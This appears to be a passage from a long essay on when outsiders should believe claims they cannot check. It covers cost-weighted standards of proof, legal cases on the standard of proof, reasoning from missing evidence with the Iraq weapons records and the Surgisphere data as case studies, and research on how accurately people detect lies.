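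A commitment shows when someone wrote a statement but not whether it was true. An author who sealed many forecasts and opens only the one that came true may just have been lucky, so outsiders need to know how many he sealed. A meditator could seal a diary entry after each session, before he had an audience to impress or a teacher's description to match, and disclose the number of entries. If he later published them all, readers could rule out that his memory had exaggerated the bliss over the years, but they would still have to take his word for how it felt on the day.

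## Setting the standard by the cost of being wrong

People sometimes have to act on a claim that is still in doubt after all the available evidence is in. A nurse, for example, has to decide whether to treat a pain that only the patient can feel. On one view, the evidence she needs depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so the patient's word might be enough for an aspirin but not for morphine.

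### Clifford's ship and James's reply

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), described a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. The shipowner stifled his doubts by reminding himself that the ship had survived many voyages and that Providence would protect the families on board. When it sailed, he sincerely believed it was safe. It sank, and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he had "no right to believe" on such evidence, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

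Clifford concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He did not say how much evidence is sufficient, and his example is persuasive largely because the passengers' lives are at risk. Few people would blame a man who believed on equally poor evidence that a toy boat would float. But Clifford thought that no belief was trivial, because careless belief becomes a habit and credulous people encourage others to lie to them.

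The American philosopher William James replied in *The Will To Believe* (1897) that people have two duties, to find truth and to avoid error, and that Clifford cared only about the second. He compared Clifford to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever to spare them a single wound. James defended believing ahead of the evidence only when the evidence could not settle the question and the choice was a "genuine option", meaning that it was important and unavoidable and that the person choosing found both alternatives believable. He accepted that scientists can nearly always wait for more evidence, though courts cannot.

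James's best example is friendship. A man who won't be friendly until he has proof that someone likes him will probably never get that proof, but trusting that she likes him may lead her to like him. This is an exception to Clifford's rule, but it covers few of the claims that outsiders cannot check, since a reader's belief in Nick Cammarata's bliss, for example, has no effect on what he felt.

James also applied his argument to religion. If a faith is true, he argued, a person who waits for proof loses its benefits as surely as a person who rejects it. *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* denies that this argument rests on benefits alone. If James had thought that benefits were enough to justify a belief, he would have had no reason to limit his argument to questions that evidence cannot settle.

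### Evidential and prudential burdens

Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden of proof evidential if it depends only on how probable a claim is, and prudential if it also depends on which mistake would do more harm. A scientist who only wants to know whether a food additive is harmful has no reason to fear one mistake more than the other. An official deciding whether to allow the additive may have such a reason, because a needless ban could do less damage than a poisonous additive. Smoke alarms are sensitive because a missed fire is worse than a false alarm. In a military crisis such as the Cuban missile crisis, a false alarm may be the worse mistake, since acting on it could start a war.

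The probability that a claim is true matters as well as the consequences of being wrong about it. Missing a real cause of cancer would be terrible, but Pigliucci and Boudry point out that anyone worried about mobile phones must also consider how likely their weak radiation is to cause cancer. A government that considered only the consequences could end up banning almost everything.

The two can be combined in one formula. Let p be the probability of the claim, C the cost of acting on it if it is false, and B the cost of not acting on it if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not acting has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is therefore the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which can be rearranged as

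**p > C ÷ (C + B)**

| Claim | Cost of acting if it is false (C) | Cost of not acting if it is true (B) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant owes the money | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The defendant is guilty | 10 | 1 | about 91% |
| The ladder is safe | 100 | 1 | about 99% |
| The building is on fire | 1 | 100 | about 1% |

The first row matches the usual civil standard. The second uses the ratio of the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. According to Ross, surveys suggest that judges take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean roughly 90%. He compares the criminal standard to a coarse fishing net, which lets many wanted fish escape along with the unwanted ones. He cites a report that fewer than 2% of complaints about sexual offences in England and Wales lead to a conviction,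 and suggests that the high standard may be part of the reason, since these crimes often happen in private.

In an example by Dare and Kingsbury, a handyman arrives to clean a homeowner's gutters and finds his own ladder too short, so the owner offers his. The handyman may fairly ask for an assurance that it is safe. Dare and Kingsbury think the owner has to give one because of the harm a fall would do, though many people would say it is because he made the claim. They write: "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls." If a fall counts as 100 uncleaned gutters and the owner's word makes it 98% likely that the ladder is safe, climbing has an expected loss of 2 uncleaned gutters and refusing has one of 0.98, so the handyman should refuse. In practice he could also test the ladder by bouncing on the bottom rung, which the calculation leaves out.

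Lawyers often treat the standard of proof as a way of dividing mistakes between the two sides. Allen (2026), in *Larry Laudan, the pursuit of truth, and the meaninglessness of burdens*, objects that nobody can know how a jury instruction will divide them, and that the effect will differ even between courtrooms. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people and convict anyone whose guilt is more than 91% likely. In the first court, 900 defendants are 99% likely to be guilty and 100 are 80% likely, so it convicts 9 innocent people and frees 80 guilty ones. In the second, the same two groups are 95% and 50% likely to be guilty, so it convicts 45 innocent people and frees 50 guilty ones. The threshold gives the decision with the lower expected harm for each defendant, but it does not produce Blackstone's ratio overall.

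### The asylum seeker's benefit of the doubt

An asylum seeker may be the only available witness to his own persecution, and people who flee often leave without papers. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, issues a handbook for officials that starts with the usual rule that whoever makes a claim must support it, but adds that officials share the duty of finding out the facts. If the applicant has made a genuine effort and still cannot support some of his statements, officials should give him the benefit of the doubt, provided they have checked all the evidence they can get and find him generally credible. His story must also be coherent, plausible and consistent with generally known facts.

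The European Union's Qualification Directive of 2011 set similar conditions and also expected people to apply as early as possible unless they had a good reason for delay. The EU adopted a regulation in 2024 to replace it.

The consequences of each mistake explain this leniency. An official who wrongly refuses an applicant may send him back to be tortured, while one who wrongly accepts him lets someone stay who has no right to. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court said that someone with only a 10% chance of persecution could still have a well-founded fear of it. That figure was for the risk of future harm, not the probability that the applicant's story was true.

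A low threshold can also make the evidence worse. If officials accepted any unsupported story, more people would invent one, and each story would have a lower likelihood ratio. The handbook's conditions limit this, but coherence is an imperfect test because a liar can rehearse a coherent story and a genuine victim may muddle the dates. Plausibility is imperfect too, because an official may reject a true story that is outside their experience, as Hume's Indian prince rejected reports of ice.

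### Whether graver allegations need stronger proof

Usually only the two people involved can observe adultery. In the High Court of Australia's *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), a husband wanted a divorce because he believed his wife had slept with a bank clerk after a dance in Tasmania. She and the clerk denied it on oath. The husband's case depended on their alleged admissions, mostly to people collecting evidence for him. The trial judge found that all the witnesses gave their evidence well. He wrote, "I do not know what to believe," and dismissed the petition. He said that in an ordinary civil case he might well have thought the probabilities favoured the husband, but he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt.

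Most of the High Court's judges thought the criminal standard did not apply to a divorce. Chief Justice Latham wanted a new trial, but the majority dismissed the husband's appeal. Justice Dixon wrote that a court must feel actually persuaded that something happened, and cannot simply compare probabilities. He said the seriousness of the allegation, the unlikelihood of such an event, and the gravity of the consequences should all affect whether the court is persuaded. Evidence that is enough to show which of two dates something happened on might not be enough to prove a grave wrong. Yet he denied there was a third standard between the civil and criminal ones.

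English lawyers had a similar dispute about children's cases. *The standard of proof in children cases* (Maclean and Hall, 2008) reports that from 1996 people generally accepted that serious allegations had to meet an enhanced standard. The House of Lords rejected this in *In re B (Children)*, holding that the standard was the ordinary balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less" in Baroness Hale's words. A girl in that case had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and after a 30-day hearing the judge could not find it more likely than not that she was telling the truth, or that he was (Garden Court Chambers, *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings*, 2008).

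Lord Hoffmann said that some earlier judges had confused the standard of proof with the inherent probability of the event (speech reprinted in part on the blog Stop Injustice Now, 2008). In a well-known illustration repeated on the blog NZ Criminal Law (2008), it takes stronger evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park in London was a lioness than to show that it was an Alsatian, but the standard for both is "more likely than not". Baroness Hale added that if someone saw the animal beside the lions' enclosure in the park's zoo, with the door open, a lion might well be more likely than a dog.

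Combining the cost formula with Bayes' rule shows why the two are easy to confuse:

**likelihood ratio needed = (C ÷ B) ÷ prior odds**

If an allegation has prior odds of 1 to 99 and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, a judge needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99 to accept it. The judge needs the same strength of evidence for an allegation that is as likely as not at the outset if wrongly accepting it would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. A ratio of exactly 99 would make the first allegation 50% likely and the second 99% likely. A judge who raised the standard for the first allegation to 99% because it was improbable would be counting its improbability twice, and would need a ratio of 9,801.

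The consequences are the only one of Dixon's three considerations that can justify a higher standard. The event's unlikelihood belongs in the prior, and a serious allegation is not always an unlikely one. Baroness Hale gave the example of a baby whose injuries show that somebody swung him against a wall. Few people looking after a baby would do this, but once it is clear that it happened, one of this baby's carers must have done it. The legal blog Head of Legal (2008) warns that it is dangerous to demand more proof of allegations that seem incredible, especially allegations of child abuse.

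The standard has to account for the consequences of both mistakes. Baroness Hale said that in cases like *In re B* both are serious, since a child may lose her family or stay with someone who will harm her. If they are about equally bad, the formula gives 50%, which is the standard the Lords chose. In 1938 a judge could reasonably have thought that wrongly branding a woman an adulteress was worse than wrongly keeping a man in a dead marriage, but that would be a reason for an openly higher standard, which Dixon said he was not applying.

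The Lords also departed from the formula by applying Hoffmann's binary rule to the past events from which a court predicts whether a child will come to harm. A 40% chance of earlier abuse therefore counts as zero. Hoffmann conceded that there was no conceptual reason for this, and that acting on unproved facts might be prudent in cases such as air raid warnings. If overlooking abuse were four times as bad as supervising a family needlessly, supervision would be worthwhile above a probability of 20%. But the rule protects families from interference based on suspicion, and a full calculation would have to count that benefit.

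### Acting on a claim without believing it

When a fire alarm sounds, people are right to leave the building even if they think somebody has probably burned some toast. The danger of staying justifies leaving, but it does not make a fire any more likely. James himself remarked that nobody could believe, just by willing it, that two one-dollar bills added up to a hundred dollars. The consequences of being wrong can therefore set the standard for acting on a claim without affecting how probable it is.

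Clifford considered the objection that the shipowner's fault lay in his action, not his belief. He agreed that a man who is certain his ship is sound should still have her examined, but replied that someone who already believes this cannot examine the evidence fairly. That is a reason to keep costs out of the estimate of probability. The shipowner went wrong by letting the expense of repairs tempt him into thinking the ship was safe.

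Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient's pain is real. If leaving real pain untreated is nine times as bad as wasting an aspirin, she should give aspirin at any probability above 10%. If giving morphine to someone who is pretending is as bad as leaving real pain untreated, she should withhold morphine at any probability below 50%. She can therefore give the aspirin and refuse the morphine without changing her opinion of the patient.

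Clifford also allowed that people sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities that do not justify belief, because acting is how they get better evidence. A reader who is curious about jhana could reason this way about a month's retreat. If missing the bliss would be 19 times as bad as wasting a month, he should go if he has more than a 5% chance of learning to reach jhana, even if he does not yet believe Cammarata.

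### Who decides what a mistake would cost

The argument from costs is easy to abuse, because whoever assigns the costs can set the standard of proof. Pascal's wager is an extreme case. If B, the cost of failing to believe in God when he exists, is infinite, the threshold falls to zero, so any nonzero probability that he exists is enough to justify belief.

James saw that someone claiming to be the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, could write to his audience with the same promise of infinite happiness. He thought they would ignore it because it was not a live possibility for them. That explains why they would ignore the promise, but not whether they would be right to. Pigliucci and Boudry see no reason why a perfect being should punish people for disbelief, and suggest that he might even congratulate sceptics on their critical thinking. The punishment is part of the doctrine in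 dispute, so Pascal was using one claim that nobody could check to lower the standard of evidence for another.

The same trick works with finite harms. Suppose a stranger says that a thousand people will die unless a passer-by gives him ten dollars. He could just as easily say a million, which would lower the threshold about a thousandfold. The passer-by therefore needs evidence for the size of the harm as well as for the rest of the story. A liar has more reason than an honest person to choose a huge number, so a larger number makes the stranger's word weaker evidence.

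Senator McCarthy could have defended his accusations by how bad he thought each kind of error was. Pigliucci and Boudry say that most people think it much worse to ruin an innocent person than to miss a real communist, but that McCarthy had presumably weighed the two differently, if he had thought about it at all. If he believed that missing a communist agent was 99 times as bad as ruining an innocent person, the formula justified acting on any probability above 1%. The formula could not be used to show that this weighting was wrong. But the lack of anything in the files to disprove his charge was hardly evidence for it. If one in 10,000 of the people he might have accused was an agent, the probability that the person he accused was one stayed close to 0.01%, far below even his own threshold.

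In other disputes, people agree about how bad the harm would be but argue about how likely it is. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of the Antarctic ice sheet melting, which nearly everyone agrees would be a disaster. People are less likely to agree about the harm when a mistake would mostly hurt one side, as a false accusation of disloyalty hurts the accused. This is one reason Sinnott-Armstrong could not find a general rule for assigning the burden of proof by its consequences.

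Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability either. Solum, in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, imagines choosing between celery, which is worth 2 points, and ice cream, which is worth 5 if it is just right and 1 if it is too cold. If both are equally likely, the ice cream is worth 3 on average, so it is the better choice. A chooser who doesn't know the chances could assume they are equal, but then adding a third possibility, "almost too cold", would lower the chance of "too cold" from a half to a third. He could also take the celery to avoid the worst outcome, or the ice cream for a chance at the best one. Solum thinks that none of these strategies is always the rational one.

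The formula does not need an exact probability. Choosing the ice cream when it is too cold loses 1 point, and choosing the celery when the ice cream is just right loses 3, so the threshold for choosing the ice cream is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Someone who knows only that the chance of the ice cream being just right is between 40% and 90% can still choose it. He needs a narrower estimate only if his range includes 25%.

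### Comparing rival stories

In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, the law professor Edward Cheng argues that civil courts should drop the 50% threshold and instead compare the probabilities of the rival stories. This avoids a puzzle known as the conjunction paradox. Suppose an injured man has to prove that a driver was careless and that the driver caused his injury. If each is 70% likely and they are independent, he has proved each by the 50% standard, yet the chance that both are true is only 49%. Cheng's comparison favors the man because his story is more than twice as probable as any of its rivals: that the driver was careless but did not cause the injury (21%), caused it without being careless (21%), or did neither (9%).

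Cheng's approach can also explain Leggatt's blue bus example. The defendant would run 80% of the town's blue buses whether or not one of them hit the victim, so this fact has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two sides' stories. A court that insists on giving the stories equal prior probabilities therefore has no reason to favour the victim's. An outsider who only wants to know whose bus it was should give the victim's story a higher prior because of the 80%.

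The most likely story may still be more likely false than true. If a claimant's story is 40% likely and three rival stories are 20% likely each, there is a 60% chance that his is wrong. If wrongly accepting his story would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it has the higher expected harm. The trial judge in the *Popi M* case made a similar mistake when he accepted the submarine theory.

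An outsider who does not have to pick one explanation learns more by adding up the probabilities of the alternatives to Cammarata's account. He might be exaggerating, misremembering, repeating what other meditators say, or describing a milder pleasure in strong words. His account could be more likely than any one of these and still be less likely than all of them combined.

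## What silence and missing evidence show

Someone who says that secret files prove a plot, or that he can enter a state of bliss at will, often shows nothing to support the claim. The views described so far disagree about whether this counts against him. People who put the burden on the claimant say that he has failed to prove his case. Defenders of default trust would still believe him unless the lack of proof is itself a specific reason for doubt. A lawyer might infer that he is hiding something. The right reaction depends on how likely we would be to see evidence if the claim were true.

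### The rule for missing evidence

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the motto "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" is usually false. The lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, for example, is evidence that no bear has been there recently. Sherlock Holmes reasoned in the same way when a dog failed to bark and he concluded that the culprit was someone the dog knew. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, used the motto about weapons in Iraq when he spoke to reporters at NATO headquarters in June 2002, and Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets.

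If finding tracks would make a bear's visit more probable, looking and finding none must make it less probable. A man who never leaves the cabin will see no tracks whether or not a bear has come, so he learns nothing from seeing none.

Stephens's argument shows only that the probability falls, not how far. If a search never turns up false evidence, the size of the fall is given by

**new odds = prior odds × chance that the search would fail if the claim were true**

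Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and a search would find evidence 90% of the time if it were. If the search finds nothing, the odds drop to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding evidence for a true claim, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 47%.

| Chance that the search would succeed if the claim were true | Probability of the claim after the search fails |
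|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Stephens suspects that the motto owes some of its popularity to medical trials, many of which are weak searches. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial with 100 patients has less than a 10% chance of including even one case, so finding none is little evidence that the drug is safe. With 3,000 patients, the chance rises to about 95%, and finding none would be good evidence.

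Evidence that would be decisive if found can therefore mean little when it is missing. One clear message from another planet would prove that intelligent life exists elsewhere, but astronomers have listened to only a small part of the sky on a small range of frequencies. Their failure to hear anything counts against such life, as Stephens says, but so slightly that Sagan's motto is nearly right in this case.

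### Fossils, flying saucers and cover-ups

Pigliucci and Boudry apply the rule to two arguments that look alike. Sceptics say that the lack of good evidence for alien spacecraft is evidence against alien visits, and creationists say that gaps in the fossil record are evidence against evolution. But few dead animals become fossils, so evolutionary theory does not predict a fossil of every intermediate form. For the gaps to count against evolution, a creationist would have to show that such fossils are much easier to find than geologists think.

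A large spacecraft landing on Earth should leave physical traces, or at least appear occasionally in high-quality footage. People have reported flying saucers since June 1947, when the pilot Kenneth Arnold said he saw some over Mount Rainier in Washington State. Pigliucci and Boudry wrote in 2013 that the only evidence offered since then was some blurry photographs, reports of strange lights and the occasional hoax.

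Ufologists usually reply that governments, or the aliens themselves, have hidden the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that aliens have visited, and that visits would leave good evidence 90% of the time if nobody hid it. Without a cover-up, the missing evidence reduces the probability of visits to 9%. If visits had a 10% chance of coming with a perfect cover-up, the probability falls to 16%. If visits were certain to come with one, it stays at 50%. A cover-up can never raise it above 50%, because the evidence would also be missing if there had been no aliens.

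Believers are right that, if aliens have visited, the missing evidence makes a cover-up more likely. In the example, the chance of a cover-up given visits rises from 10% to 53%. The chance that aliens have visited falls, but the two chances are easy to confuse.

An outsider should take the claim of a cover-up more seriously if he has separate evidence for it. Stephens imagines sharing his cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. He would then learn nothing about bears from clean snow, but he already knows about the friend's habit and did not invent it to explain the snow. Pigliucci and Boudry likewise require an independent reason for expecting no evidence. Without one, the claim of a cover-up is an excuse like those of the dragon's owner, each of which made his claim less probable.

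Missing evidence can support a suspicion if the missing thing should exist whether or not the suspicion is true. For example, a single page cut out of a diary is some evidence that the page contained something embarrassing, because people seldom cut out dull pages.

### How people judge arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks often illustrate the fallacy called the argument from ignorance with "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argued that many arguments of this kind are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are merely weak. In its experiment, people read dialogues on two topics, including a drug's side effects, and judged how convinced a character should be. They found an argument more convincing if it rested on 50 tests instead of one, and if the character already leaned towards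 the conclusion. They also found the argument that a drug was toxic because a test had shown an effect more convincing than the argument that it was safe because no test had.

People are often right to give positive evidence more weight than negative evidence. Suppose a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and correctly clears 95% of safe ones, and half of the drugs tested are toxic. A positive result then makes it 93% likely that the drug is toxic, but a negative result makes it only 76% likely that the drug is safe.

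Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, tried other topics, such as whether privatising public transport was beneficial. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University for ratings from 0 to 10. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and those from a poor source, such as passers-by in a television interview, averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The average was 4.47 when the listener's initial belief was stronger and 4.32 when it was weaker. All three differences were in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but the ratings cannot show whether people changed their beliefs by the right amount.

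The ghost argument is that something exists because there is no evidence against it. Hahn and colleagues thought that even this argument could be sound if the records were complete enough. For example, the organiser of a staff picnic might say that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied yet, this is almost no evidence that he is coming, but if everybody has replied, Smith is coming.

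They tested this on 72 undergraduates with four kinds of record: a library catalogue, hospital notes, a railway timetable and a newspaper archive. The students gave an average rating of 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing, but only 4.0 to the argument that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was there. They also drew firmer conclusions from timetables about train stops than from newspapers about whether two countries had a secret treaty. They were right to, since a timetable lists every stop, while journalists may never learn of a secret treaty.

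Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the argument that ghosts exist because no one has disproved them is weak for two reasons. People have no test that would reliably detect ghosts, and ghosts are improbable to begin with. Some philosophers instead call the argument a fallacy because it illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues answer that this only labels the argument as bad. If the lack of disproof were good evidence for ghosts, the speaker would have met the burden by pointing to it. People therefore have to work out what the missing evidence shows before they can decide whether the speaker has met the burden.

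### Whether people are suspicious enough of silence

Economists have argued that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who could prove his quality but says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver before the receiver acted. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they had repeated feedback.

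If the information is a number from 1 to 5 and senders hide only the 1s and 2s, the average hidden number is 1.5. A receiver who takes silence to mean nothing and guesses 3 will therefore guess far too high. Jin and colleagues found that senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and that how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. Senders withheld bad news partly because they expected receivers to guess too high.

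Outsiders who cannot check a claim lack repeated feedback on whether they were right to trust it. A shopper who buys a bad product finds out, but a reader who trusts a closed archive may never learn what was in it. Misplaced trust is therefore likely to last longest where the most is withheld.

People are also slow to suspect a partial disclosure. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a recent experiment in which senders had several facts to disclose. Senders expected more suspicion about the facts they left out, especially if they disclosed only one, but receivers did not become more suspicious. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, found that people were less sceptical of silence when scepticism would have made them think worse of themselves, but no more sceptical than usual when it would have flattered them.

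An outsider can also be too suspicious of silence, since some insiders, like the sellers who had lost their proof, have no evidence to show. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes insiders whose information is exact but old. If it costs something to certify how recent the information is, insiders with fresh information pay and those with stale information stay silent. Their silence is a sign that their information is out of date, rather than that they have something to hide.

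### Iraq's missing records

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer without inspectors present and kept poor records. It also hid a biological weapons programme until 1995.

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and demanded a complete account of its weapons programmes. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages and said it had no such weapons. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, reported in January 2003 that the account left serious gaps. One Iraqi document suggested that about 6,500 chemical bombs, holding about 1,000 tonnes of agent, were unaccounted for. The American and British governments treated such gaps as signs that Iraq still had weapons. Blix told the Council in February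 that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the unaccounted-for weapons existed.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

Suppose that an observer in late 2002 gave odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that Iraq had a weapons stockpile. A government that still had the weapons could not prove that it had destroyed them, so the weight of the missing proof depended on how often a government that had destroyed them would also fail to prove it. If that happened 80% of the time, the missing proof had a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 and raised the probability to 83%. If it happened 10% of the time, the ratio was 10 and the probability rose to 98%.

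American officials had some reason to favour the lower figure, because South Africa had secretly dismantled its nuclear bombs and later satisfied inspectors by opening its sites and surviving records. But Iraq had destroyed its weapons to keep them from the inspectors. Doing so broke the Council's rules, so its officials had a motive not to write it down. This makes the higher figure more plausible and the gaps weak evidence.

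The inspectors' failure to find a stockpile was evidence against its existence. By mid-February 2003 they had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. If these inspections had an even chance of finding signs of a large stockpile, their failure to do so halved the odds that one existed. Together with the higher figure for missing records, this would have reduced the observer's estimate from 80% to about 71%.

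Stephens thinks Rumsfeld's motto was wrong about Iraq because the inspectors had searched. But the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. When Rumsfeld spoke in June 2002, nobody had searched on the ground for more than three years, so the motto was close to true, though it was much less true by February 2003.

Iraq's history of hiding weapons was independent evidence for a cover-up, so governments could reasonably give the inspections less weight than they have in the example. They could also say that Resolution 1441 had put the burden of proof on Iraq. That burden made it reasonable to say Iraq had not met its obligations, but it did not make the weapons more likely to exist.

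### Surgisphere's missing data

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19. The study reported that patients who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company near Chicago whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. Other researchers soon noticed oddities in the figures, and the other three authors asked independent reviewers to examine the data.

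Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts and an audit report, saying this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers then withdrew, according to *Retraction*, a summary from the European Academy of Neurology. Desai had earlier said the authors were getting an audit, MyJoyOnline reports. In June, three of the authors asked for the paper to be retracted, saying they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources" (quoted in The Scientist's *Lancet Retracts Surgisphere's Study on Hydroxychloroquine*).

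Confidentiality is a legitimate reason to keep patients' records private. Suppose that before the dispute an outsider was 95% sure the company's data were genuine, and that one in five companies with genuine data would refuse to show reviewers the records, while a company without genuine data would always refuse. The refusal then lowers the outsider's confidence that the data are genuine to 79%, which is a reason for concern but far from proof of fraud.

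The Hospitalist's *Could the Surgisphere Lancet and NEJM retractions debacle happen again?* describes stronger evidence. *The Guardian* found that hospitals that had supposedly contributed data had never heard of Surgisphere, which confidentiality could not explain. If this finding had a 1% chance of occurring with genuine data and was certain otherwise, the probability that the data were genuine falls from 79% to about 4%.

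Surgisphere's silence was also more suspicious than Iraq's because the company could have ended it more easily. It could have let a reviewer inspect the records on its own computers or asked a few hospitals to confirm that they had supplied data, whereas Iraq could not produce records that nobody had made.

The study also had fewer people who could vouch for its data than its list of authors suggested. Mandeep Mehra, the lead author, told the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which retracted another study based on Surgisphere's data, that not all the authors had access to the raw data. The Hospitalist concludes that the academic authors apparently had none. They were outsiders too, so their names added little to Desai's word. The Lancet Group later required at least one reviewer of such studies to know the dataset well, but that reviewer might still not check that the patients exist.

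Retracting the study removed a piece of evidence that the drugs were harmful, but it did not show that they were safe or useful. Results announced the next day from RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in Britain, showed that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths in hospital patients.

### Reasons that are hard to put into words

If an insider would have given a better argument had one existed, offering a weak one can count against him. For example, an employer who reads a reference praising an applicant only for her handwriting should think less of her, because a referee who admired her work would have mentioned it. Similarly, a barrister who offers only a feeble argument after weeks of preparation gives the impression that there is no better one.

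Failure to give reasons is much weaker evidence against a claim when people with good reasons often cannot state them. Suppose an experienced nurse says that a patient is about to get worse. The prior probability is 5%, and she is ten times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, so her warning raises the probability to about 34%. A doctor asks why, and she cannot say. If she can explain 40% of her true warnings and 10% of her false ones, her failure to explain this one lowers the probability to about 26%. The doctor should still be much more worried than before she spoke.

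Now suppose an engineer with the same record says that a bridge is about to collapse but cannot say why. An engineer who was right could nearly always point to a crack or a calculation. If she could do so 99% of the time when she was right and 10% of the time when she was wrong, her failure to do so lowers the probability that the bridge is about to collapse from 34% to about 0.6%, well below the 5% it started at.

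Cammarata is more like the nurse. People find it hard to describe even ordinary pleasures, so someone who had really felt jhana would probably describe it vaguely. But a person without good reasons can also say that their reasons are hard to put into words. The nurse deserves more trust than such a person because her colleagues can check how often her earlier warnings came true.

### Settling a particular dispute

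People can find out what a failed search shows by testing the search on things they know are there. Airport managers hide dummy weapons in luggage and count how many the screeners find. Weapons inspectors could practise on sites where their own side had hidden equipment. If they found nine in ten of the hidden items, finding nothing in a foreign country would be strong evidence that nothing was there, at least if its government was no better at hiding things.

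The best guide to interpreting missing records is similar cases in which the truth later came out. Someone judging the gaps in Iraq's weapons records needed to know how often governments that had destroyed weapons could document it, but there were few cases to compare. For a company's refusal to be audited, they would want to know how often companies with genuine data refuse.

If the insider gives a reason for secrecy, the outsider can propose an independent audit to which the reason does not apply. An insider who refuses that too can no longer use that reason as an excuse. Both sides should agree beforehand which result would count against them, following Popper's advice to psychoanalysts.

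Outsiders cannot observe Cammarata's bliss, but they could collect other evidence that is missing. Most of the commenters Scott Alexander counted said they had experienced jhana, but people who had tried meditation, felt nothing and lost interest were unlikely to read the post. A retreat could ask everyone who enrolled, including those who left early, what they had felt.

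## How often doubted reports proved true once they could be tested

People who believe reports by default and people who want proof from the claimant also disagree about the factual question of how often uncheckable reports are true. For reports of inner states, this was once a matter of opinion, but since the 1970s researchers have found ways to test several kinds that others had doubted.

### Whether outsiders can spot a lie

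Resident Contrarian thought he could often tell by instinct when someone was lying. If most people could do this, outsiders would have less need of other evidence. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of 206 documents. The 24,483 people studied tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised 61% of the truths but 47% of the lies.

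These judges labeled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, so a hunch that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A listener who is 90% sure that a speaker is honest should still be 88% sure after having such a hunch. Few people seem to be unusually good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best score in these studies, about 75%, was no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced, and experienced judges did no better than beginners.

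Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, suspected that people detect lies poorly because they attend to too many weak signs. They told some judges to consider only how detailed a statement was. In two of their nine studies, these judges' ratings classified 65% to 67% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for judges who could use any sign. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and accepted a statement if they rated its detail at six or more out of ten. They correctly classified 91% of the truthful people and 67% of the liars. Their verdict that someone is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7, which would lower the listener's probability that the claim is true from 90% to about 55%.

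That study was small, but the advantage of using one sign has partly held up since. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated two of the other experiments with 549 people. Judges who used only detail, with an explicit rule for deciding, were right 67% of the time. Judges who used four signs, including detail, were right 64.2% of the time, and those who used detail without an explicit rule were right 62.4% of the time. All three groups did better than Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges, so guidance probably helps.

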